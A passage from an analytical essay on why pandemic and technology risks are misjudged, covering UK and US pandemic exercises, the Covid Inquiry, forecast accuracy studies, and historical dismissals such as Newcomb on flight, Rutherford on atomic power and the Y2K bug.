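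The UK Government gave a much more favourable account in *About Exercise Cygnus*, saying that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and taken forward actions on each. That need not contradict Hallett, because officials can take an action forward for three years without finishing it. Some of the people who would have to act may not have known the lessons at all. Peters, a reporter for the local government magazine The MJ, wrote that the Inquiry had heard that Whitehall kept the lessons secret from local government, although eight local emergency forums had taken part in the exercise.

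Putting Yellowhammer first was defensible, since leaving without a deal could have disrupted medicine and food supplies on a known date. But a government that always moves its planners to emergencies with a known date will never finish preparing for those that could come at any time, such as pandemics.

### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the United States ran a larger exercise, described in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new bird flu and carry it home by air, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. Participants took up the scenario 47 days after that case. They came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, among others. The scenario's forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital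 treatment and 586,000 to die.

The exercise showed that HHS, which federal plans named as the lead agency, had no power to give other departments tasks and no money to pay them. The law on major disasters, which releases emergency funds after a hurricane, did not clearly cover a pandemic. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and would have to ask Congress for it. American factories also could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and in a pandemic the countries that made them would be competing for the same stock.

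The New York Times obtained a draft of these findings and published them in March 2020, in an article that survives on Pulse Uganda as *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. HuffPost relayed the newspaper's conclusion that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The exercise ended in August 2019 and the final report is dated January 2020, so the administration had too little time to build a mask factory or pass a disaster law. The stronger criticism is about the years before the exercise. HHS designed it because swine flu, Ebola and Zika had already shown that the country was badly prepared for such emergencies, and swine flu had come a decade earlier.

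### Planning for the wrong disease

Both exercises simulated influenza. In Britain, that choice came from confidential assessments in which officials described a "reasonable worst case" for each danger, meaning the worst version they thought plausible enough to plan for. Hallett published the figures for deaths.

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
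| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, official figures put deaths involving Covid-19 in the United Kingdom at more than 225,000, over a thousand times the 2019 estimate of deaths from a new disease. That estimate was based on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease with 8,096 cases worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Four of the cases were in Britain, and all four patients survived. The health department used SARS as its only model even though the government's scientific advisers, who had called another new disease "likely", had declined to estimate its impact.

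The department had generalised from a single case, SARS. SARS could be contained largely because people seldom carried it without symptoms, so doctors could find the sick and isolate them. A coronavirus that spread from people who felt well would behave more like flu, and nothing about SARS ruled out such a virus. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus, appeared in 2012 and also did not spread widely, but two contained outbreaks are weak evidence that a third will be contained. Hallett's table of past pandemics lists a coronavirus as a possible cause of the "Russian flu" of 1889, which killed about 132,000 people in Britain.

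Planning for the wrong disease explains only part of what went wrong. Covid killed a little over a quarter as many people as the flu scenario assumed, so a country ready for that flu should have had more than enough hospital beds and protective equipment. Cygnus had shown that Britain was not ready for it. The choice of flu did more damage to plans for treating and containing the virus, because Tamiflu does not work against coronaviruses and the flu scenario assumed that nothing would stop the virus from spreading. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine". He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, "half" agreed. Whitty said that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

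Officials had also rehearsed for coronaviruses, with three exercises on SARS in 2003 and 2004 and two on MERS in 2016 and 2018. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, three imaginary patients with MERS became 50 cases with 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. No one was made responsible for the actions, and neither the briefing paper nor the comparison was complete when Covid arrived. The health department had paused the quarantine work during a "workload prioritisation exercise".

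South Korea and Taiwan had built up their testing after MERS and SARS, and both found and isolated cases quickly in January 2020. Hallett treats this as evidence that preparation works, and it probably is. Their foresight is less remarkable, though, because they had suffered the outbreaks that Britain escaped.

Several government bodies told the Inquiry that Covid was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, arguing that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Hindsight could have biased her judgement, but not the evidence from 2016, which includes the minutes of Exercise Alice and some of the repeated assurances that a national plan for SARS existed. The government never managed to produce that plan when she asked for it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil emergencies secretariat, made a better argument in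 the government's defence. She said that her staff could not have planned for many different pandemics, and that the system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them. That policy was sensible in principle, but the general capabilities did not exist.

### The index that ranked the United States and Britain first

In 2019 people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic, and the first Global Health Security Index supported that view. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index that October, having developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used mostly public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, covering subjects such as laboratories, emergency plans and access to health care. They combined the answers into a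 score out of 100. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th with 54.

By May 2022 the United States had counted a million Covid deaths. New Zealand had kept the virus out for most of two years and lost very few people. Critics concluded that the index was worthless, or even that it measured the opposite of preparedness.

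*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, but the data cannot show that trust was the cause, because these countries differ from others in many ways.

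Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They used excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year, because poor countries with few tests had missed most of their Covid deaths. They also adjusted for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores on the index had lower death rates.

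An invented example shows why age matters so much. Suppose an infection kills 5 per cent of people over 70 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If everybody catches it, a country with a fifth of its people over 70 loses about 1.1 per cent of its population, and one with 4 per cent over 70 loses about 0.3 per cent. The older country's death rate is nearly four times as high, even with identical care. Rich countries tend to have older populations and to score well on the index, so a comparison that didn't adjust for age was bound to make the index look bad.

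Some of the people who had built the index worked on the second study, so they had a reason to want this result, though most epidemiologists would make the same corrections. Even the corrections do not explain why the United States, at the top of the index, did much worse than Canada and Japan, which scored lower. Japan's population is also far older. The index measured whether a country had laboratories and plans, but it could not measure whether leaders would use them. Britain had a flu strategy from 2011, but Hallett found that ministers "virtually abandoned" it when they first faced the virus.

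### January to March 2020

Chinese officials reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let laboratories elsewhere design tests. On 20 January the Chinese authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading from person to person, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

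The best early warnings came that same week. In *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 January, two former American officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, urged the government to act at once to prevent an American epidemic. On 31 January, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong estimated in *The Lancet* that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had been infected by 25 January, when the official count for all of China was below 2,000. They put the epidemic's doubling time at 6.4 days and warned that outbreaks in large cities abroad could become inevitable.

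Others were telling the public to worry about flu. BuzzFeed News gave that advice in a headline in late January, and on 1 February *The Washington Post* called flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". On 17 February *USA Today* reported that Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease specialist, considered the coronavirus danger in the United States "just minuscule" and wanted people to take precautions against flu.

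These statements were correct when they were made. Flu had killed thousands of Americans that winter, and the country had only a handful of confirmed coronavirus cases. But the *Post*'s headline depended entirely on the words "for now." If infections double every 6.4 days, ten become about ten million after 20 doublings, or a little over four months. The comparison with flu was reliable enough for a reader deciding whether to cancel a trip that weekend, but not for a health minister deciding whether to order masks. The statements also left out that so little testing was being done that the number of confirmed cases was a poor measure of the number of infections.

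On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told Americans that the virus would spread within the country and that daily life might be severely disrupted. By then Italy had begun to seal off towns in the north. In Britain COBR had been meeting since 24 January, but Boris Johnson did not chair it until 2 March. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Johnson advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

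In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called the response of all four British governments "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". She held that the warning signs were clear once scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports her finding that "misleading assurances" from the health department had made matters worse. Ministers believed that plans were in place, so the earlier complacency contributed to the delay.

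The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) gives the most quoted number, that locking down a week earlier would have avoided about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. That figure comes from a model and depends on how fast infections were doubling in mid-March 2020 and how far people had already changed their habits before the law required it. Infections were doubling once or twice a week that month, so the estimate is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had locked down on 16 March.

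### Forecasts that somebody scored

Newspaper remarks are a poor guide to what informed people expected, for the same reason that lists of bad predictions are. But three groups gave numbers that others could check.

Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by people who did exceptionally well in earlier prediction tournaments. On 20 February 2020, its forecasters gave only a 3 per cent chance that the WHO would have counted more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases by 20 March, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalled in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020). The count on 20 March was about 234,000.

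The error is easier to understand when cases in China are separated from cases elsewhere. On 20 February the WHO had counted about 75,700 cases, all but 1,100 or so of them in China, where new cases were falling. The worldwide total needed to grow less than threefold in a month to pass 200,000, but its growth was slowing. Outside China the count rose from about 1,100 to about 153,000 in 29 days, doubling roughly every four days. The total hid the start of this growth because it consisted mostly of cases from China's shrinking epidemic. In the forecasters' defence, more than half of the cases outside China were then on a single cruise ship. One miss cannot show that a group is badly calibrated, but the best general forecasters available did fail to predict how the pandemic would grow over the next month.

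Specialists did little better over short periods. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020. Each expert gave probabilities, which the researchers averaged with equal weights. On 16 and 17 March, 18 experts predicted the number of cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined estimate was about 20,000, with an 80 per cent interval of roughly 10,000 to 80,000. The CDC's count was about 122,000, six times the estimate and well above the interval. Testing expanded quickly in those two weeks, so the experts had to predict the growth in testing as well as the spread of the virus.

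The experts' longer forecast was closer. When the country had recorded around a hundred deaths, they expected about 200,000 Americans to die by the end of the year, with a range reaching about a million. The actual toll was about 350,000, so they underestimated the threat but did not dismiss it. Over the whole series, the group's average was more consistently accurate than any one expert, although some individual usually beat it on a given question.

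For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) questioned 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020. Each made four predictions for the end of the year: how many people in Britain would die, how many would catch the virus, and what share of infected people would die in Britain and worldwide. For each prediction, they also gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

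The typical expert predicted 30,000 British deaths and the typical layperson 25,000, but the official count was about 75,000. Three of a well-calibrated person's four ranges should have contained the true figure. The experts averaged 1.8, and laypeople did considerably worse, even those who scored well on a numeracy test. So expertise helped, but the experts were far too confident. The predictions were too low partly because of a second wave that depended on decisions ministers had not yet made in April, but that uncertainty was a reason to give wider ranges.

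People guessed too low in all three cases, but the cases all come from the same few months of one epidemic. They are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and they cannot show that experts underrate outbreaks in general. In 1976, advisers put the chance of a swine flu pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent, and their estimates did not turn out to be too low. During Covid, psychologists also ran experiments on whether people misjudge growth itself, which can separate that cause of low guesses from others.

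### Why governments spend after a disaster

If ministers had accepted the risk, something else must have held back the spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for the reason in American elections. They matched county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief, paid after a flood or storm, and on preparedness, spent beforehand to reduce the damage. They then tested whether the president's party gained votes, compared with earlier elections, in counties that received more of either.

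Voters rewarded relief spending, especially payments made directly to people, but the researchers found no reward for preparedness spending. This gave politicians an electoral incentive to keep favoring relief. Over the two decades to 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness. By comparing preparedness spending with the damage from later disasters, the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage.

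The problem is worse for pandemics because major ones are rare. If they come about three times a century, as Fineberg estimated, the chance of one during a four-year term is about 11 per cent. A leader who pays for stockpiles will probably leave office before anyone needs them, and opponents can call the money wasted. If the stockpiles work, few people will notice the harm they prevented.

The preparedness grants in the study were not awarded at random, and counties that sought them may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The $15 is an average for a small programme that could choose the most useful projects, so a programme ten times larger might save much less per dollar. Voters may also not have known about the grants, since a raised riverbank is easier to overlook than a cheque. If so, better publicity might help where appeals to foresight would not. The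 sample includes floods and storms but no pandemics. Flood defences protect the county that gets them, while detecting a new virus mostly benefits people elsewhere, so the incentive to spend on pandemics is probably even weaker.

Hallett reached a similar view without the statistics. She wrote that politicians may be tempted to concentrate on the immediate problem, and that preparing for a pandemic costs money and "involves preparing for an event that may never happen". Her argument that Covid proves the spending worthwhile is hasty, because she considers the cost of a pandemic but not its probability.

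### Preparedness in 2025 and 2026

Covid gave politicians a strong reminder of the danger of pandemics, so the years since are a fair test of whether such reminders last. In the United States, much of the money has already gone. In March 2025 HHS moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in grants to state and local health bodies because, it said, the pandemic was over. There is a case for ending the grants, since Congress had provided the money for Covid. But states were also using it to pay for laboratories and disease monitoring, and several went to court to keep it. In August the department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Its leaders said the technology did not protect well enough against respiratory viruses. Many vaccine scientists disagreed, and pointed out that mRNA vaccines are the quickest to redesign for a new virus. The United States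 also left the WHO in January 2026.

Britain has kept more of its preparedness system. The government ran a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, and has promised £1 billion for a biosecurity centre, mainly to deal with animal diseases. Officials replaced the old planning scenarios with more general ones in 2022, and the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic from an unknown pathogen among the most significant risks.

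The UK Government (2026) replied to the Module 2 report in March and broadly agreed with its recommendations. It declined to legally require officials to assess how their decisions affect children's rights, arguing that this could become a mechanical exercise. The improvements it listed included a new "Concept of Operations" for each catastrophic risk, setting out who does what in an emergency. The organisers of Exercise Cygnus had asked for such a document for pandemics in July 2017, and it now exists in draft.

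Pandemics now get less attention outside government. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), published by BCI, an association for people who keep organisations running through disruptions, noted that BCI's members ranked a pandemic 15th among likely incidents, behind dangers such as computer failures. The national register, by contrast, rated it highest for impact. The members may well be right about the likelihood, but an event that comes about three times a century will almost never appear on a list of what to expect next year, so an organisation that plans from such a list will not prepare for it.

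## Older dismissals, and the warnings and promises that failed

Most arguments from past errors cite cases older than the internet and Covid-19, such as an astronomer who ruled out aeroplanes or a physicist who laughed at atomic power. These cases are worth reading closely because a famous quotation seldom includes the reasoning behind it. For three of the four cases below, either the doubter's own text or a report from the same week survives. The fourth, a forecast of mobile-phone use, is known mainly from retellings.

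### Newcomb on flying machines

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his time, wrote in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) that "no possible combination" of known substances, machinery and kinds of power would let people fly long distances. He thought this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

Newcomb explains in his preface that the essay came mainly from *The Independent*, a weekly magazine. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates the article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. By the time the book came out, the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, though few people believed them. Newcomb had become less hopeful. In the 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he called it "quite likely" that the new century would reveal natural forces able to carry people between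 continents. In the book he called it "not impossible".

His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can hold itself up if it flies about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew this, because he wrote in the same essay that a plate moving fast enough could bear any weight. At that speed the doubled machine needs about 11 times the power of the original, so flight depended on how much power an engine could deliver for its weight. Newcomb wrote only of steam and electricity, while the Wrights built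 a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower.

He also asked how a pilot could land. He argued that a machine that stays up only by moving will drop when it stops, and that any engine failure would be fatal. Glider pilots had already answered both objections. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made some 2,000 glides without an engine in the 1890s, tipping his wings back to slow down and landing on his feet. *McClure's*, which later printed Newcomb's 1901 article, had published pictures of him in 1894. Gliding was dangerous, and Lilienthal died after a crash, but Newcomb was wrong to write that no inventor had even put a solution on paper.

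Newcomb cited sound physical laws but misjudged what engineers could build within them. Recent events seemed to support him. Two weeks before his article appeared, a flying machine that Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had built with government money fell straight into the Potomac River.

Newcomb had also foreseen that people would remind him of philosophers who had declared things impossible and then seen them done. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a poor inference, especially about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He pointed out that mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before they proved it impossible. More recently, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to bring down rain with dynamite, and enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who correctly called the idea absurd.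 Newcomb's logic was sound, but he was wrong to apply it to the flying machine.

Newcomb was slow to change his mind. In September 1908 he published another article on the limits of flight, while Wilbur Wright was flying before crowds in France. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported in New Zealand that Newcomb did not share the public's belief in great progress. He died the next year. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence against him. In 1906 the same magazine had doubted the Wrights' reports of their long flights, though its doubts are much less famous.

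### Rutherford on atomic power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter-century of work on splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, said he had warned those who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

That is a reporter's summary, and other versions differ in ways that affect whether he was wrong. In the cable printed in New Zealand as the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), he claims that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. In a version that historians often quote, he limits the remark to the means and knowledge then available. In his biographer A. S. Eve's version, he adds that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale. The limited claim was true in 1933, but the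 claim in Eve's version was proved false in the 1950s, when nuclear power stations began to supply electricity.

Rutherford was thinking of experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. When a proton enters a lithium nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases about 17 million electron-volts, a unit of energy used for particles. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton told the same meeting about a machine that gave each proton 0.7 million. About one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus just to return the energy put in. Far fewer than one in a million did, and nobody has ever built a power station that way.

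Leo Szilard, who later argued with Fermi about secrecy, read about the speech in a newspaper and thought it over on a walk around London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the walk to 12 September. Szilard recalled that, as he crossed a street near Russell Square, he saw a way around the problem of missed shots. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, each split could cause two more. From one neutron, 80 doublings would give about 10²⁴, enough to split every atom in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

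Szilard did not know which element would do this, or whether any would. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and Zionist leader, tried to find him £2,000 to test the elements one by one. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Physicists did not discover until the end of 1938 that uranium splits, and the first sustained chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

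Rutherford was right about protons. He was wrong only if he meant his verdict to cover every method that anyone might later discover, and nobody yet knew the physics that would have corrected him. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the possibility more seriously in private and advised a senior official, Maurice Hankey, to keep an eye on it. If so, he combined public dismissal with a small precaution, and the charge of complacency fits him poorly.

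### *The New York Times* on rockets

In 1919 the Smithsonian published *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, a paper by the American physicist Robert Goddard. Most of it was about how to send instruments higher than balloons could go. Goddard also calculated how large a rocket would have to be to escape the earth, and suggested proving that one had escaped by crashing it, loaded with flash powder, into the dark side of the moon.

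The newspaper answered on 13 January 1920 in an unsigned editorial item headed "A Severe Strain on Credulity". The writer claimed that a rocket could not accelerate once it left the atmosphere, because it needed "something better than a vacuum against which to react". The writer added that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

The editorial was wrong about physics that Isaac Newton had published in 1687. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so it does not need air. If a rocket with a mass of 100 kilograms throws one kilogram of gas backwards at 2,000 metres a second, the other 99 kilograms gain about 20 metres a second in the opposite direction, whatever surrounds them. Goddard had also checked this by experiment. Nordling (2019), in *100 Years Ago*, notes that the paper mocked in the editorial described firing tests in a vacuum.

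The rest of the item was more generous. The writer called the rocket "practicable, and therefore promising" for exploring the upper atmosphere, according to the full text reprinted in the blog post *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums*. He also granted that it might reach the moon if it gained enough speed before leaving the air. People who quote only the sentence about high schools make a mistake about thrust look like a dismissal of rocketry.

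On 17 July 1969, while the Apollo 11 crew was on its way to the moon, the newspaper printed a correction stating that a rocket can work in a vacuum. In *Robert H. Goddard Story*, Gruntman objects that the wording suggests scientists settled the matter only after 1920. He also blames the press attacks for making Goddard secretive and so harming American rocketry. That may be partly true, but the attacks were only part of the publicity. Clark University, Goddard's employer, has collected headlines from January 1920 such as "Savant Invents Rocket Which Will Hit Moon", and by February people were volunteering to ride to Mars. Such enthusiasm could have made a shy man withdraw just as easily as the ridicule could.

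### McKinsey's 900,000 telephones

According to the version in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile-phone subscribers in 2000 and that the technology was not worth pursuing. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times the forecast.

The documentation is weak. *The Economist* in 1999 and, later, the newsletter So What? both presented 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world, and neither quotes McKinsey's report. *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, does not mention McKinsey and attributes the number to a document that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. The American figure probably did exist, but who produced it and what advice came with it are much less certain.

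The forecast that people now cite as a dismissal persuaded Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television business, to invest in mobile networks. According to the company history, he came across the filing in 1981. He bought licences to run mobile networks for about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered, and used AT&T's projections to persuade banks to accept the licences as collateral. By 1989 he was paying $350 per resident for a rival's licences. In 1993 AT&T agreed to merge with his company in a deal worth $11.5 billion.

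Low forecasts were common, even among companies that wanted mobile phones to succeed. Time's *Shocker in 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would* describes a 1980 projection by Motorola, which made the equipment, of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. That figure covers only part of the country and may not count subscribers, but it was still far too low.

The mistake here was about demand. According to So What?, McKinsey pointed to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs. These problems were real, and a forecast based on them might have been about right if nothing had improved. But RCR Wireless reports that the United States passed one million subscribers less than four years after the commercial launch in October 1983. The forecast had therefore already failed by 1987, and anyone still relying on it could have noticed. Growing from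 one million to 109 million subscribers took almost seven doublings, or about one every two years.

### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tried to classify such errors in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they point to. In a "failure of imagination", he reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital ones still undiscovered. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of the first and Rutherford as an example of the second.

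| Case | Where the error lay | Clarke's category |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1903 | Engineering | Nerve, with reservations |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Physics still undiscovered | Imagination |
| *The New York Times*, 1920 | Physics known since 1687 | Neither |
| McKinsey, about 1980 | Demand | Neither |

Rutherford is a good example of dismissal, at least in the stronger versions of his remark. Szilard had no better facts, but he allowed for an element that nobody had found.

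Newcomb is a more awkward example. He readily imagined undiscovered forces, and wrote that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or some way of reversing gravity, might make flight possible. He lacked confidence in ordinary mechanics, and that confidence is what Clarke meant by nerve. But Clarke's definition also requires the facts to point to an "inescapable conclusion", and hindsight makes conclusions look inescapable. The evidence was mixed in October 1903, when Langley's machine had just crashed into the river.

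The *Times* writer had his facts wrong, which is an earlier mistake than either of Clarke's categories describes. Clarke wrote mainly about what science permits, and he also had no category for misjudging what people will buy. Better batteries and lower prices were enough to make McKinsey's forecast wrong, without the discovery of any new law of nature.

### Quotations that fall apart

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. People usually trace the quotation to collections of errors from the 1980s, some forty years later, and nobody has produced a speech or letter containing it. The number may come from something his son told IBM's shareholders in 1953. Salesmen had taken the plans for one model, the IBM 701, to likely customers, expecting orders for five machines, and had returned with 18. If so, the quotation turned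 the expected orders from one sales trip into a forecast for the whole world.

Ken Olsen's remark is better documented. Olsen ran Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, and at a conference in Boston in 1977 he reportedly said there was no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. The usual source is David Ahl, who had left DEC after it turned down his proposal for a small computer. Olsen later explained that he had meant a central machine running the household, controlling the lights and planning the meals, and his own family used computers at home. The explanation is believable, though it came after the fact. DEC was still slow to sell personal computers, which is better evidence of complacency than the quotation.

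The third favourite is an 1876 internal memo in which the telegraph company Western Union supposedly called the telephone "inherently of no value to us". No one has found the original. The nearest thing to it is a 1922 memoir by the lawyer Chauncey Depew, who recalled that the company's president, William Orton, had advised him not to invest in the telephone because it was only a toy. Depew wrote this more than forty years later.

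Western Union's actions do not match the memo. In 1877 it went into the telephone business itself, using equipment by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray, and left in 1879 under a settlement that gave it a share of the Bell company's rental income. Odlyzko (2000), in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, considers the decision to stay with telegraphy fateful but thinks it seemed reasonable at the time. Early telephones connected only two fixed points, and as late as 1900 basic service in New York cost about half of an average household's income. American telephone companies took in less money than the post office until the 1910s.

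### Promises that failed

Atomic power has attracted excessive hopes as well as mistaken dismissals. In September 1954, 21 years after Rutherford's speech, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear stations now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but customers still pay according to how much they use.

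Some of Strauss's defenders believe he was thinking of fusion, which his commission was working on in secret. Either way, the promise was a poor one. Uranium is cheap for the energy it yields, but most of the cost of nuclear power goes into building the station, and the wires that deliver the electricity cost money too. Strauss could have made the comparison in 1954 with hydroelectric dams, which have always had free fuel and whose owners still charge for electricity by the unit.

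Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled scooter he had invented, in December 2001 after a year of rumours. He told *Time* that it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy, and hoped to be making 10,000 a week within about a year. By the time production ended in 2020, the company had sold about 140,000, or 14 weeks' output at that rate. The machine worked as promised, but Kamen had overestimated demand, whereas McKinsey had underestimated it. Few people wanted a scooter that cost about $5,000, went little faster than a bicycle and was poorly suited to both pavements and roads.

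Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to signal its commitment to the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within the decade, and McKinsey estimated in 2022 that it could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030. A year after the name change, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against an original target of 500,000 by the end of 2022. The division responsible for the metaverse lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024.

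Neither deadline has quite passed, so "failed" is provisional. But the metaverse has had nothing like the growth of online services in 1995, when the internet also looked unimpressive. Subscriptions to those services were doubling about once a year, without a single company spending billions to attract people.

### A false alarm and an unsettled case

The 1976 swine flu campaign is unusually easy to classify as a false alarm, because the vaccine cannot explain why no pandemic came. The virus killed one recruit at Fort Dix, the New Jersey army camp where it had appeared, and disappeared within weeks, long before vaccination began in October. It also did not spread in countries that vaccinated hardly anyone.

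The campaign also did some harm. In December the government suspended it after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all. That harm would have been small compared with the benefit of vaccination in a severe pandemic. But the government began vaccinating people before it knew whether the virus was spreading, which strengthens Russell Alexander's case for stockpiling the vaccine first.

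The year-2000 computer bug is much harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 34 in 1999 (99 − 65) but −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). Engineers warned that such errors could stop payrolls, power stations and air traffic control. Organisations spent years checking and rewriting software, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

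That quiet night is almost no evidence either way, because little would have gone wrong whether the repairs had worked or the danger had never been serious.

Better evidence comes from places where people skipped the repairs or made them badly. Some of it shows that the fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome tests, and a ground station stopped processing data from American spy satellites. Other evidence suggests that many organisations spent too much. The economist John Quiggin has pointed out that countries such as Italy, which started late and spent little, had hardly more trouble than those that spent heavily, and that the same was true of small firms that waited to fix whatever broke.

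Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters relied less on old software and bought programs that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. This weakens Quiggin's comparison but does not refute it, because small firms in the same country had similar machines and suppliers. Repairing the systems that ran banks, hospitals and power grids was probably sensible, while much of the checking of minor equipment probably cost more than the failures would have. People who cite the bug as a hoax or as a triumph of preparation are generalising from part of the work.

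### Why cases cannot supply an error rate

Reading a case closely can show where its argument failed. Newcomb judged aircraft by the engines he knew, McKinsey apparently judged mobile phones by the handsets of 1980, and Stoll judged online shopping by the payment systems of 1995. All three treated a present limit as permanent, and a reader who recognises that mistake can look for it in new arguments.

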